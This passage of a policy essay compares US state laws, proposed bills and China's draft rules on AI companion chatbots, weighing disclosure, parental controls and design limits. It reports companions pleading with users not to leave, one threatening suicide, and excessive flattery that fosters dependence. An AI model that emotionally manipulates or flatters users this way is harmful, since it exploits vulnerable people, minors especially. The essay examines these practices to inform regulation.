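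Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction* describes the reminder and exit rules and predicts that the requirements will seriously challenge start-ups. The exit rule is the clearest response to the farewell hook because it applies when someone tries to leave and protects people of any age.

The rule on dependence is more troubling. A company cannot assess how dependent its users are without profiling them, so the draft would require the kind of emotional inference that European data-protection law restricts. Such profiling would raise many false alarms, like the depression detector in the earlier example. It would also show the company which users it could most easily keep.

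The Measures aim to safeguard national security as well as protect users, as Chen (2026) notes in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the draft as moving beyond China's earlier focus on controlling content to address wider social risks. A state that can inspect such services may itself be a risk to users who tell an AI companion things they would not say in public.

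### Disclosure or limits on design?

The table shows what each measure would do about "Please don't leave, I need you!"

| Measure | Said to an adult | Said to a 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Allowed, with a notice every three hours | Same |
| California, SB 243 | Allowed | Allowed, with a break reminder every three hours |
| California, SB 1119 | Allowed if the company checks ages | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
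| New York, second law | Allowed after an age check | Banned |
| Addictive Design Act (proposed) | Allowed | Probably banned |
| China, 2025 draft | Probably banned if it obstructs leaving | Same |

The American measures protect adults almost entirely through disclosure requirements. This is a large omission, since only about a tenth of Character.AI's American accounts were registered to minors. The reason is partly constitutional, because American courts accept restrictions for children more readily than for adults.

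In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose argues for lighter rules on behalf of the think tank ITIF. She recommends transparency, narrow safeguards and better parental controls, because families differ in what they want and parents know their children. She would let parents mark a child's device once, so apps could recognise an underage user without collecting identity documents from everyone. She advises policymakers not to set time limits, blame sycophancy or talk of "addiction", and warns that a patchwork of state laws will be hard to follow.

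Critics of disclosure say that most users already know they are talking to a machine, so telling them again changes little. The evidence mostly supports them. The woman whose companion threatened suicide knew that it was not real but was still frightened. Many people in the farewell experiments took care not to hurt a chatbot's feelings. In the e-book experiment, labelling books as sponsored did not clearly change how many people chose them.

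This is a stronger objection to the 2025 state laws than to Ambrose, who also advises against relying on warning labels. It also doesn't apply to every kind of disclosure. In the trial of the barking cartoon dog, a warning that users could dismiss made them less likely to follow manipulative suggestions. Unlike a notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human, that warning appeared next to a particular reply and alerted users to something they had not noticed.

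Parental controls are more promising, particularly for notifications and time limits, which a parent can set once. They also partly address the objection to fixed time limits, since a parent can allow a longer session for homework. But they can do little about what the chatbot says. Only half of regular users noticed excessive flattery in a test that asked them to look for problems, so a parent who rarely sees the conversation is unlikely to notice it. Parental controls also don't protect adults, and the children most at risk may not have a parent who will set them.

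SB 1119 combines the two approaches fairly sensibly. Parents can change the defaults on time, memory and notifications, but if no parent links an account, the protective settings stay on. Whatever a parent chooses, the company remains responsible for the chatbot's pleas to stay and excessive flattery. The compromise is untested, and the time limits are crude, because an hour of chatting may be harmless for one teenager and a serious problem for another. Ambrose and the sponsors of the Addictive Design Act at least agree that the government should fund more research, and the bill would provide $3 million for it.
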